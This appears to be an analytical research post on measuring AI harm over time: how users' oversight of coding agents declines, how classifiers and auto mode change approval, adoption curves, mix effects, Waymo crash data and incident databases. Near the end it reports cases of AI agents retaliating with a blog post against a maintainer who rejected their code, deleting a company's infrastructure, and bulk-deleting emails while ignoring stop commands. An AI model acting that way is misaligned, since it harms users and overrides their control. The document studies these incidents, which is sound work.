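The agent makes half as many errors in the last row as in the first, but uncaught errors are 50% more common because the share that users miss has tripled, from 5% to 15%. The errors that users catch fall from 9.5% of tasks to 4.25%, so a company that logged only corrections would record less than half as many errors while the harm increased.

The effect is strongest where supervision was good to begin with. If users caught 20% of errors at first and later caught 10%, the share they missed would rise only from 80% to 90%, and halving the error rate would more than make up for it. The formula also treats all errors as equally bad. A user who stops reading trivial edits and concentrates on commands that delete data may catch fewer errors but prevent more harm.

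Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic interprets this as more autonomy with better results. However, interventions at best count the errors that people catch. Suppose staff originally caught 5.4 of 6 errors per session and missed 0.6. If they later caught 3.3 of 3.7, they missed only 0.4, but if they caught 3.3 of 4.5, they missed 1.2, twice as many as before. The higher success rate suggests that they missed fewer errors. But Claude judged which tasks succeeded, and it could have counted a task as a success when a mistake left no sign in the session.

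Interruptions rise with experience, which is a better argument that users aren't becoming complacent. It suggests that experienced users stop approving each step and watch the work, stepping in when something goes wrong. But only 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or corrections. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some happened because users wanted to take the next step themselves. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more correction.

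People who delegate more may also be better at spotting mistakes. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and rated each user's knowledge of the task. Claude typically took about five actions per prompt from a novice and about twelve per prompt from an expert. Most of this difference came from the kinds of task and user. After adjusting for those, the month and the model family, each of the four steps from novice to expert added 9% more actions, or about 40% altogether. When a session ran into trouble, experts reached a verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. If experts also notice more errors, the extra autonomy goes partly to the people best able to supervise it.

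### How often people stop a dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that directly measured the share of errors caught. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and, partway through, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own projects at risk, so they may have been less careful than real users. But real users also approve 97% of permission requests, most of them presumably harmless. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests people review a few large decisions more carefully than a stream of small ones.

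Given these results, the 95% in the table looks very optimistic for step-by-step approval. Further inattention would do limited damage, because if the share of dangerous commands caught fell from 17% to 5%, the share that gets through would rise by only about a seventh.

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its paid plans. In this mode, a classifier checks the agent's actions and blocks those it flags as dangerous, and the user no longer has to approve each one. The autonomy that users delegate could therefore jump in a day, even if the model and users' trust in it stayed the same.

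Harm did not necessarily rise with it. In the experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers had caught only six of the 116 it missed, so adding human approval to the classifier would have helped little. Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. Anthropic also had an interest in justifying a product change.

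Many people were not reviewing carefully before the default changed. A quarter of interactive sessions already started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. Auto mode would give those users more protection than they had before, but a count of human approvals would show only a loss of oversight.

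### What happens to drivers' attention

Researchers have studied the same problem in cars for longer. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research group, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab lent volunteers cars with partial automation, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to watch the road and be ready to take over. According to the corrected results in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), ten people who drove a Volvo S90 for a month became more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement while using the system. They also became 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel, though the ratio may be this large because they very rarely did so at first.

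*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* describes a study of 29 Volvo drivers in groups of 10, 10 and 9. The first two groups were more distracted in the second half of the month than in the first. The third was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024). That group drove after Volvo had updated the steering and the attention reminders, but its members also drove more on highways, so the researchers could not attribute the difference to the software. Some drivers' attention may decline over weeks, while others' may be poor from the first day.

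The other experiment in the 2024 report involved 14 people who were new to Tesla's Autopilot. When the car detected no movement of the steering wheel, it displayed a reminder, then sounded more urgent alarms, and finally slowed down and locked the driver out of the system. Between the first and fourth weeks, the number of first reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while escalations to the more urgent alarms fell by 64%. Drivers had learned to nudge the wheel just in time. They also looked away and took their hands off the wheel more often around the reminders. Anyone tracking only the urgent alarms would have concluded that drivers were becoming more attentive. There were only 72 escalations in about 12,000 miles, but the pattern resembles the fall in interventions among Anthropic's staff. That fall could also mean either better performance or less checking.

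None of these studies measured crashes. IIHS noted in 2020 that field tests had suggested automatic speed and distance control improves safety, but neither field tests nor insurance claims showed a similar benefit from adding automatic steering. Lower attention may have cancelled out the benefit of better steering, or automatic steering may prevent few crashes. A driver also has seconds to correct a mistake, while a programmer can often test code before releasing it. The driving studies are therefore better evidence that attention declines than that coding agents will cause more harm.

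### How a small improvement can bring in many users

A system also gains influence when more people adopt it, and adoption can accelerate sharply after a modest improvement.

People differ in how good a tool has to be before they will use it. Suppose the success rates they require follow a bell curve with an average of 80% and a standard deviation of five percentage points. A tool that succeeds 65% of the time satisfies almost nobody. At 70% it satisfies about 2% of people, at 75% about 16%, and at 80% half.

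Users also persuade others. Let x be the share of the population using a tool, b the number of people each user recruits per month when almost everyone else is still a non-user, and d the share of users who give up each month. The share using the tool in the next month is

x′ = x + bx(1 − x) − dx

If the monthly adoption rate per user, b, is less than the monthly abandonment rate, d, use of the tool falls to zero. If b is greater, use spreads until it levels off at a fraction 1 − d/b of the population. With b = 0.20 and d = 0.18, use grows by about 2% a month at first and levels off at 10% of the population. If an update raises b to 0.24 and lowers d to 0.14, use grows by about 10% a month at first and levels off at 42%. Changing each rate by about a fifth roughly quadruples the eventual number of users.

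Use rises fastest when it reaches half its final level. If use starts at 1% of the population, that would be more than three years after the update. A surge in use can therefore be a delayed effect of an old improvement, and people may credit it to the newest model.

### Coding agents in 2025 and 2026

Coding agents are the most clearly dated example of fast adoption. In *Agentic Much?* (2026), Robbes, Matricon and colleagues searched 128,018 GitHub projects for traces of agents, such as instruction files and labels that credit an agent as co-author. They estimated that 22 to 29% had adopted one by February 21, 2026. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) gives 15 to 19% for mid-October 2025. Both figures probably miss some use, because developers can switch off many of these traces.

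Adoption accelerated in late February 2025, when Anthropic first released Claude Code, and again in mid-May, when several companies released agents. It slowed in the autumn and picked up sharply at the start of 2026. Robbes and colleagues connect this last change with models from late 2025, such as Claude Opus 4.5, that had been trained to use tools better. The timing fits, but model quality cannot be the whole explanation, because GitHub Copilot and Cursor also offer Claude models and their adoption has been steadier than Claude Code's, which changed pace at every one of these points. Some changes came from a single decision, as when the home-automation project ioBroker introduced agents across all 48 of its repositories almost overnight.

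Agents' work seems to have grown faster than the number of projects using them. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that, excluding routine bots, the share of commits (saved sets of changes) with signs of AI authorship in the projects it followed rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. An indicator that counted only the projects using agents would have missed most of that increase.

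Weekly users of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, grew faster still, increasing about eightfold in five months, while the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising steadily. The user figures in the table come from OpenAI, partly through Fortune (2026) and two reports on the Chinese business site Huxiu, *被骂了一年的Codex，怎么突然爆了？* (2026) and *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026).

| Time in 2026 | Weekly users | Main changes since the previous figure |
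|---|---|---|
| Start of the year | about 600,000 | |
| Early March | over 1.6 million | GPT-5.3-Codex model, desktop app |
| Early June | over 5 million | GPT-5.5 model, ability to operate a computer, office plug-ins, access through ChatGPT's mobile app |
| Late August | over 20 million | further integration with ChatGPT |

Fortune reported that OpenAI credited the new model with more than tripling the number of users by March. But the desktop app came out at about the same time, and more than a million people downloaded it. Huxiu also points to free usage allowances, lower running costs and heavy advertising. Public user totals can't separate the model's effect from these other influences, but OpenAI could do so by giving the new model to a random half of its users while keeping the app and price the same for everyone.

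The change in who uses Codex suggests that the product mattered a great deal. By June, about 20% of users did office work other than software development, and their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). Someone who wants a spreadsheet probably gains more from a simple app and document tools than from a model that scores better on a programming test.

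The August figure is even harder to interpret. In July, OpenAI had announced milestones for Codex together with a related product, ChatGPT Work, so the count may cover more than it did in June. An outside tracker cited by Huxiu put Claude Code's growth over the four weeks to August 10 at 5.2%, compared with 20.8% for Codex. Huxiu argues that Claude Code grew more slowly because most of the developers who were easy to persuade already used it. In the adoption formula, growth also slows as a tool approaches its ceiling, so a flatter usage curve does not mean that the model has stopped improving.

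New users may also change how well people supervise agents. Help Net Security's *Codex knowledge work expands into research, reports, and spreadsheets* (2026) reports that about half of Codex users were running several tasks at once by early June, up from less than a third in mid-April. Someone following four tasks has less attention for each. Anthropic says that software is unusually easy to check because people can run it and see whether it works, while legal, medical or financial work may take considerable effort to verify. As agents spread into those fields, users may catch a smaller share of errors even if each person is as careful as before.

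## How exposure, risk per use and the mix of uses combine in an aggregate figure

As agents spread from software into legal, medical and financial work, the total harm depends on how much people use them for each kind of work and how often each kind goes wrong. Let Nₖ be the exposure for one kind of use, k, such as the number of conversations about health, and let rₖ be the average number of harmful events per use. Then, adding up all kinds of use,

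expected harmful events = Σₖ Nₖrₖ

### More use can outweigh lower risk

ChatGPT's weekly users grew about 2.4-fold between March 2025 and September 2026. If the risk to each user fell by 40% over the same period, the expected number of harmful events would still rise by 44%, because 2.4 × 0.6 = 1.44. Risk per user would have to fall by 58% to keep the number steady.

The result also depends on the unit of exposure. If each user also held 50% more conversations, and the 40% fall was in the risk per conversation, events would more than double (2.4 × 1.5 × 0.6 = 2.16). A count of weekly users would not reflect the extra conversations.

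The formula gives an average that holds even when one fault causes many events at once, but actual totals can be very different. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that an update harms 1,000 people has the same expected value as one certain injury a year, although the incident count would be zero in most years.

### How the average can rise when every use becomes safer

Many published indicators are averages over all uses. If sₖ is the share of use that belongs to kind k, the average risk is R = Σₖ sₖrₖ. It can change because the risks change or because the shares do, and the two parts add up exactly:

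ΔR = Σₖ s̄ₖΔrₖ + Σₖ r̄ₖΔsₖ

Here Δ means the change between two periods, and a bar means the average of the values before and after. The left-hand sum is the change within each kind of use, and the right-hand sum is the mix effect.

In this invented example, a chatbot becomes a fifth safer in both of its uses, while personal advice doubles its share of conversations:

| | Share before | Share after | Risk before | Risk after |
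|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | 5% | 10% | 8% | 6.4% |
| Technical help | 95% | 90% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| All conversations | 100% | 100% | 0.88% | 1.00% |

The average risk rises by a seventh. Changes within each use lower it by 0.21 percentage points, and the mix effect raises it by 0.34.

A rise caused by a change in the mix of uses is still a rise in harm, because more people are bringing the chatbot the problems it handles worst. But rolling back the latest update might not help, and could make each conversation riskier. An update may also cause part of the change in mix, for example by making the chatbot warmer, so that people confide in it more.

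The split also depends on how uses are categorized. If people who used to ask about first dates begin to ask about divorces, an analyst with a single category for relationships will see a higher risk within that category and may attribute the increase to the model. The formula also works with groups of users, or with competing models that gain and lose traffic, in place of kinds of use.

### Conversations that could mislead Claude's users

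Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, estimated the risk of "disempowerment" by topic from about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude in one week of December 2025. They define a conversation as disempowering if it leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not their own, or act against their values. A transcript seldom shows what the person did afterwards, so they rated the potential for each on a scale from none to severe. For example, the potential for false beliefs, which they call reality distortion potential, is severe when Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot.

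Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first discarded conversations that looked irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining 110,233, about 7% of the total. To validate these ratings, the researchers had a person rate 50 conversations on seven scales. Opus and the person agreed exactly in 74% of the 350 ratings and were within one level of each other in 96%. In a separate check on 5,000 conversations, Haiku wrongly discarded about 12% of those with moderate or severe potential, so the published rates may be somewhat low.

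Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The sample contained more than 1,100 such conversations, so the random sampling error is only about 6% of the reported rate in either direction. Misclassification is a larger concern. If the two classifiers together wrongly labeled one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, two-thirds of the reported figure. A test on 50 conversations cannot rule out an error that rare. Sharma and colleagues advise against treating their rates as precise.

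The differences between topics are large enough that they would remain even if the estimates contained substantial error. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with about 5% for health and under 1% for software development. (A chart description in Anthropic's summary of the study gives about 9.5% for relationships.) Software was also the most common topic, at about 40% of conversations, which keeps the overall average low.

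With differences this large, a small shift in topics visibly changes the average. The study's counts for the three types of distortion imply that 0.9% to 1.9% of all conversations had moderate or severe potential for distortion, depending on how much the types overlap. If one conversation in a hundred moved from software to relationships, this average would rise by about 0.08 percentage points, or 4 to 9% of its value, even if Claude answered in the same way. A conversation in the study can belong to several topics, so an exact split would first require assigning each conversation to a single topic.

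Sharma and colleagues apply a rate of 0.076% to a hypothetical chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, which gives about 76,000 conversations a day with severe reality distortion potential. If use then grew 2.4-fold and the rate fell by 40%, the number would rise to about 109,000. Both totals assume that Claude's rate applies to a chatbot that may have quite different users. A product with less programming and more personal conversation would probably have a higher rate, and the researchers expect rates to differ considerably between companies.

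The 76,000 figure does not count injuries either. The researchers found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, such as statements of agreement or actions based on it, in 0.048% of conversations, about a tenth of the share with moderate or severe reality distortion potential. They regard 0.048% as a likely lower bound, because people may act on bad advice without returning to say so. However, they could test the classifier that detects these signs on only a handful of known cases.

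### Why the share rose during 2025

Anthropic keeps conversations longer if users rate them with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in 563,612 rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose during the year, most sharply around June 2025. They plot the rise but give no single figure for its size. The combined rates stayed below 10%. By November 2025, mild reality distortion potential had reached about 5% of rated conversations, and moderate signs that the user was in a vulnerable state about 4%. Signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs reached about 1% in August and then partly declined.

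The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 in May, but it took several months, and the researchers argue that a new model alone would have produced an immediate jump. This is reasonable evidence against a purely technical cause. It does not rule out a contribution from the new models, because users may need time to discover what a model will go along with, and a model that responds differently may gradually attract different users.

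A change in the mix of topics explains part of the rise. All six of the riskiest topics became more common among rated conversations, while software became less common. Rates also rose within the risky topics, so both sums in the formula were positive. The changes in mix and rates may be connected. In months when mental health made up more of the rated conversations, the rate of disempowerment potential within that topic was also higher, with a correlation of 0.92. This could mean that people return for more of this kind of conversation, but any two quantities that both rise over a year tend to correlate.

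The mix of people who leave ratings may have changed as well. As models improve, fewer users have a reason to complain about broken code or wrong answers, so every other kind of conversation makes up a larger share of the ratings. In the paper's monthly figures, the share of ratings that were thumbs-up rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. If the number of thumbs-up ratings stayed the same and only complaints fell, the share of every other kind of conversation would rise by about 11% in relative terms. Most of the increase in the thumbs-up share came before May 2025, while the sharp rise in disempowerment potential came after it. The drop in complaints therefore looks like a minor cause of that rise, unless people also stopped giving a thumbs-up to routine work.

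Users' apparent vulnerability increased more than any other factor the study tracked. More vulnerable people may have started using Claude or rating its answers, or the same people may have become more willing to talk about their troubles. Either would raise the rate within a topic even if the model had not changed. Anthropic also reports that sycophancy, the most common way in which Claude distorted users' picture of reality, has declined from one generation of models to the next. If so, Claude was becoming less prone to sycophancy while the share of worrying conversations grew, which suggests that the users changed. But Anthropic is reporting on its own models, and a general measure of sycophancy may not capture how Claude treats someone in a crisis.

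Updates could also make each conversation riskier by rewarding answers that users rate highly. Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential than to others, and OpenAI had added a reward based on such ratings before the GPT-4o episode. Sharma and colleagues tested whether Anthropic's training would push in the same direction. They generated 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts and selected among them with the kind of scoring model that Anthropic uses in training. The selected answers were about as likely to be disempowering as the rest, so the scoring model did not favor such answers, as users seemed to, but it did little to filter them out either.

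### Signs of distress among ChatGPT's users

OpenAI publishes a different kind of rate, the share of people who show signs of a crisis. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company gave initial estimates for three groups:

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
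| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The message figure for suicide also includes less explicit signs and thoughts without a plan. The Decoder calculated that, with roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, the percentages correspond to about 560,000 people in the top row and 1.2 million in each of the others. Some people belong to more than one group, so adding the numbers would count them more than once.

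These estimates describe exposure and do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Some people in any large population are in crisis during a given week, and the number who mention it to a chatbot will grow as more people use one. Harm depends on the number of these conversations multiplied by the chance that ChatGPT responds badly. OpenAI reported that an update to its GPT-5 model had cut the rate of responses that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80%. With a 65% cut, there would be 16% fewer poor responses even if the number of these conversations grew 2.4-fold. OpenAI did not report the rate of poor responses in ordinary use, so these estimates cannot be used to calculate how many people received one.

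The apparent size of an improvement also depends on which conversations are averaged. In a test of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, the share of answers that met OpenAI's standards rose from 27% to 92%, so failures fell by 89%. OpenAI estimated that failures fell by 65% in real traffic. It chose the test cases because they were likely to produce bad answers, and it warns that their error rates do not represent normal use.

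Small detection errors matter here, as they do for Claude. OpenAI compares this to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The company expects to revise its definitions and methods, and says future figures may not be comparable with these. If the 0.15% figure rises to 0.20% in a later report, the cause could be more distress, a different set of users or a more sensitive detector.

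### Crashes per mile

Driverless cars have a firmer denominator. A mile is the same unit in every city and every year, and US operators have to report their crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers on similar streets:

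| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The figures include crashes that were another driver's fault. Waymo does the analysis itself but publishes the identifiers of the crash reports so that others can repeat it. In an earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles, which the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* accepted, Waymo found 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections.

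Even this comparison requires adjustments. About a third of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate for injuries. It makes no such correction for the other two rows, which probably makes human drivers look somewhat better there than they are. Waymo also gives more weight to human crash rates in the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because otherwise a taxi service that works mainly in busy centers would be compared with drivers on quiet suburban streets.

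The reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, mostly because human drivers crash far more often per mile in San Francisco. The overall 82% therefore depends on where Waymo drives. If 20 million of its San Francisco miles had been in Los Angeles instead, and each city's crash rates had stayed the same, the overall reduction would have been about 80% without any change in how the cars drove.

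Waymo's reduction in injury crashes was 82% at about 170 million miles, at 220 million (Waymo, 2026) and at 271 million. The number of crashes still grew. At 0.67 per million miles, the roughly 51 million miles driven between the end of March and the end of June 2026 would have added about 34 injury crashes. The reduction in serious crashes rose from 92% to 94% and then 95%, but the latest figure is based on only about three Waymo crashes, so one more or one fewer would change it noticeably.

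The average also covers very different kinds of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had about 404. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 for human drivers. Rear-end crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, so further improvement at intersections would barely change the total.

### The school-bus recall

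In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's fleet had a fault that did not show up in its crash record, which remained far better than that of human drivers. Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off, and wait until it turns off its flashing lights and folds in its stop sign. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the regulator NHTSA, Waymo stated that its cars would sometimes stop for a bus, or begin to, and then drive on too early. A software update released on August 20, 2025 introduced the fault, and another released on November 5 was supposed to remove it, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to the case page of the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

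By December, the Austin school district had documented 19 illegal passes, Michigan Public (2025) reported. The count later reached at least two dozen, including at least four after the software fix, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. None led to a collision, so none entered the crash rate. If one had injured a child, it would have added only one case to Waymo's total of roughly 180 injury crashes.

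Miles are also the wrong denominator for this fault, because a car can only pass a school bus illegally when it meets one. Waymo told CBS News that its cars safely handle thousands of such encounters a week across the country and do better than human drivers. But the violations in the count come from one district, so dividing them by national encounters would make the rate look too low. The company also pointed to more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers in Austin, but human drivers there vastly outnumber Waymo's cars. A fair comparison would need the number of stopped buses each group met.

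The system could also fail through human error. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past, according to preliminary NTSB findings reported in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Five other vehicles passed the same bus. Updating the driving software would not necessarily prevent this kind of error, which depends on the assistant's training and on what the assistant can see.

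In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that, according to the agency, most of the reported incidents happened after November 17, 2025, when Waymo said the fix had reached all its cars. But the inquiry began 354 days after that date, while only 89 days separated the faulty release from it. At a constant daily rate, about 80% of the incidents would have come after the fix, so a bare majority would point to a lower rate than before, though school holidays shorten the later period. The regulator still has reason to object, because a recall is meant to remove a fault and some cars were still passing stopped buses.

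## How events become recorded incidents

The known school-bus violations by Waymo's cars come from Austin, where the school district kept a list. In a city where nobody kept one, the same mistake would probably have left no record. Before any harmful event appears in a database, someone has to notice it, someone has to report it, and an editor or a program has to accept the report:

recorded incidents = events × share noticed × share reported × share accepted

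Each share refers to the events that passed the stage before, and the number of events is exposure times risk per use. In this invented example, four different changes each double the count:

| | Events | Noticed | Reported | Accepted | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 | 20% | 5% | 60% | 60 |
| More harm | 20,000 | 20% | 5% | 60% | 120 |
| Better monitoring | 10,000 | 40% | 5% | 60% | 120 |
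| More publicity | 10,000 | 20% | 10% | 60% | 120 |
| Less harm, better monitoring, more publicity | 5,000 | 40% | 10% | 60% | 120 |

The smaller the share of events recorded, the more the count can grow without any increase in harm. At the starting point, only 0.6% of events are recorded, so the count could rise more than 160-fold before it reached the true number. Where the law requires reports and companies comply, the share is already close to 100%, so more complete recording can add little to the count.

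The share of events that people notice can also fall, for example when users check an agent's work less closely. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can search the logs, but it cannot see what people do with an open-weight model, which they download and run themselves. For this reason, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that reporting should involve the whole supply chain. If users moved from hosted models to open ones, developers would know of fewer incidents even if the harm stayed the same.

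Matias and Zhang believe that New York's RAISE Act, a law on the most advanced AI models, gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting incidents, and they propose making reports easier to file. They also point out that no common standard exists for AI incidents, so the people who run each database decide what to accept.

### Two databases, ten times apart

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. The OECD's incident monitor recorded 435 in a single month at the start of 2026 and was averaging more than 300 a month, about ten times the AI Incident Database's 2025 rate. Both sets of figures come from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as summarized in Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*.

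The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both rely heavily on news reports, so most of the gap between them probably comes from how they find and accept incidents. Editors decide what enters the AI Incident Database. The OECD's monitor picks out events from a large collection of news articles, and AI-generated text explains why each one qualifies. The monitor's definition of an incident is broad. According to its entry on Barclays, the bank was using more AI and cutting its workforce by 5%, and the monitor classed this as an incident because people lost their jobs. In another entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*, the monitor recorded a news story about a different organization's monthly total of more than 300 events as a single incident.

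The OECD also notes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Using this share adjusts for journalists' growing interest in AI, but not for how much AI is used. The share could also fall just because newspapers print more about product launches and share prices.

### What one editor's search can add

*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents from May to July 2026. The previous edition reported 109 for the three months before. The increase is weak evidence that incidents became more frequent, because only 56 of the 148 are dated between May and July. Another 88 happened earlier, 12 of them before 2025, and four have no date.

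Sorting incidents by event date causes a different problem, because late additions keep raising the counts for past years. The same batch included 41 incidents from 2025, equal to 11% of the AI Index's total for that year. If the Index sorts by event date, the 2024 count had an extra year to collect late additions, so the rise from 233 incidents in 2024 to 362 in 2025 probably understates the growth the database will eventually show.

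Fifteen of the 148 entries concern Kosovo. Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated videos around the country's election, looked more closely at the local press, and then collected older cases that foreign media had ignored. Fourteen of the 15 went into the category for political influence operations, which would otherwise have contained 11 incidents instead of 25. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. The search still improved the record by adding real events that had been missing.

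### The Loss of Control Observatory

A coding agent that deletes someone's files seldom makes the news. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for such cases on the social network X. They work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, which runs the Loss of Control Observatory with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that a system's developers or users did not intend. They also count "scheming-related" behavior, in which a system acts against someone's wishes or conceals something but does not do both.

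They reached their count in four steps:

1. They collected 3,391,950 posts from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026. Each post mentioned AI along with either a term for scheming or an expression of shock or fear, and included an image or a link to a shared chat.
2. A cheap language model discarded posts that were clearly irrelevant and kept doubtful ones. This left 183,420.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 read each remaining post and its images and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. A score of 5 requires a transcript or screenshot that clearly shows the behavior and makes an innocent explanation less likely than a scheming-related one. In all, 895 posts scored 5 or more.
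4. Software merged posts about the same event, and the researchers checked 14 widely shared cases by hand. This left 698 incidents.

Two experts rated 52 posts to check the scoring. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.70, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Claude's agreement with their combined scores was 0.77. However, the researchers had picked the 52 posts to include examples of each behavior, whereas only about one in 205 of the posts Claude scored for the study qualified. A test on 52 posts cannot show how often Claude wrongly accepts a post.

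Such errors could make up a large part of the total, but a steady error rate would not explain the increase in incidents. If Claude wrongly accepted one post in a thousand, about 31 of the 65 incidents in the first month and 53 of the 319 in the last would be false. Genuine incidents would then have risen from 34 to 266, nearly eightfold, compared with 4.9-fold in the published figures. Errors could exaggerate the growth only if the error rate rose, for example because fake screenshots became more convincing.

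The total also depends heavily on the minimum score. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a minimum of 6 would have left 182.

No incident scored 9, and only one scored 8. In that case, an AI agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library, and after a volunteer maintainer rejected it, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. In another case, Claude Code deleted a company's entire online infrastructure, including two and a half years of students' work. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found nothing catastrophic, and they concede that the most damaging cases may have been mistakes in interpreting an instruction.

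The AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of these incidents. One of the incidents involved an agent that bulk-deleted a user's emails while ignoring her commands to stop. The database lists what appears to be the same case with an incident date of February 23, 2026, but the entry was added in May at the earliest.

### Does the comparison with other posts remove reporting effects?

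Incidents rose from 65 in the first 32 days to 319 in the last 32, or from about two a day to ten. This increase is far too large to be chance. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared it with two baselines to see whether people were simply posting more. Posts that combined AI with a negative reaction rose only 1.3-fold, and posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449. Among posts that passed the screening, the share containing a credible incident therefore nearly tripled, from 0.21% to 0.61%.

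This comparison corrects for anything that affects all the posts equally, such as growth in the number of people who discuss AI on X, but not for a change in how likely witnesses are to post good evidence. Suppose 10,000 people saw an agent misbehave in both the first and last months, but the share who posted a clear screenshot rose from 0.65% to 3.19%. The incident counts would be 65 and 319, and if other talk about misbehaving AI grew by 1.7 times, the results would match every published figure. More than 99% of the posts in the baseline contain no credible incident, so the baseline mostly reflects how much people talk about the subject.

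Witnesses may have become more likely to post evidence. People were moving from chatbots to coding agents, which leave a step-by-step log that is easy to photograph, and cases like the matplotlib one taught programmers what to look for. None of these changes had to be large for the count of recorded incidents to rise several-fold. If the number of events, the share of events noticed, the share of those reported and the share of reports accepted each rose by 49%, the count would be 4.9 times as high.

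Adjusting for the baseline could also remove too much. Real incidents prompt discussion, so more misbehavior may have caused part of the 1.7-fold rise. The growth in actual events could therefore be larger or smaller than the remaining threefold increase.

Even if events did increase, each use of an agent may not have become riskier. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* found that the share of commits with signs of AI authorship roughly quadrupled between December 2025 and March 2026 in the projects it tracked. The commit and incident data cover different periods, and commits are only one measure of use, but growth of that size could account for most of the rise in incidents.

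Shaffer Shane and colleagues list ten new models and agent frameworks that came out during the study, including Claude Opus 4.5 and the open-source framework OpenClaw in November and GPT-5.3-Codex in February. They suggest more capable models, wider use of agents, changes in reporting and changes in how the models tend to behave as possible causes, but don't claim to know which mattered most. Timing alone cannot identify the cause, because with ten releases in five months almost any increase would follow one of them. A better test would compare incidents per user of a single product before and after an update. The observatory lacks the usage data needed for this, though the developers have it.

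### The count fell and then recovered

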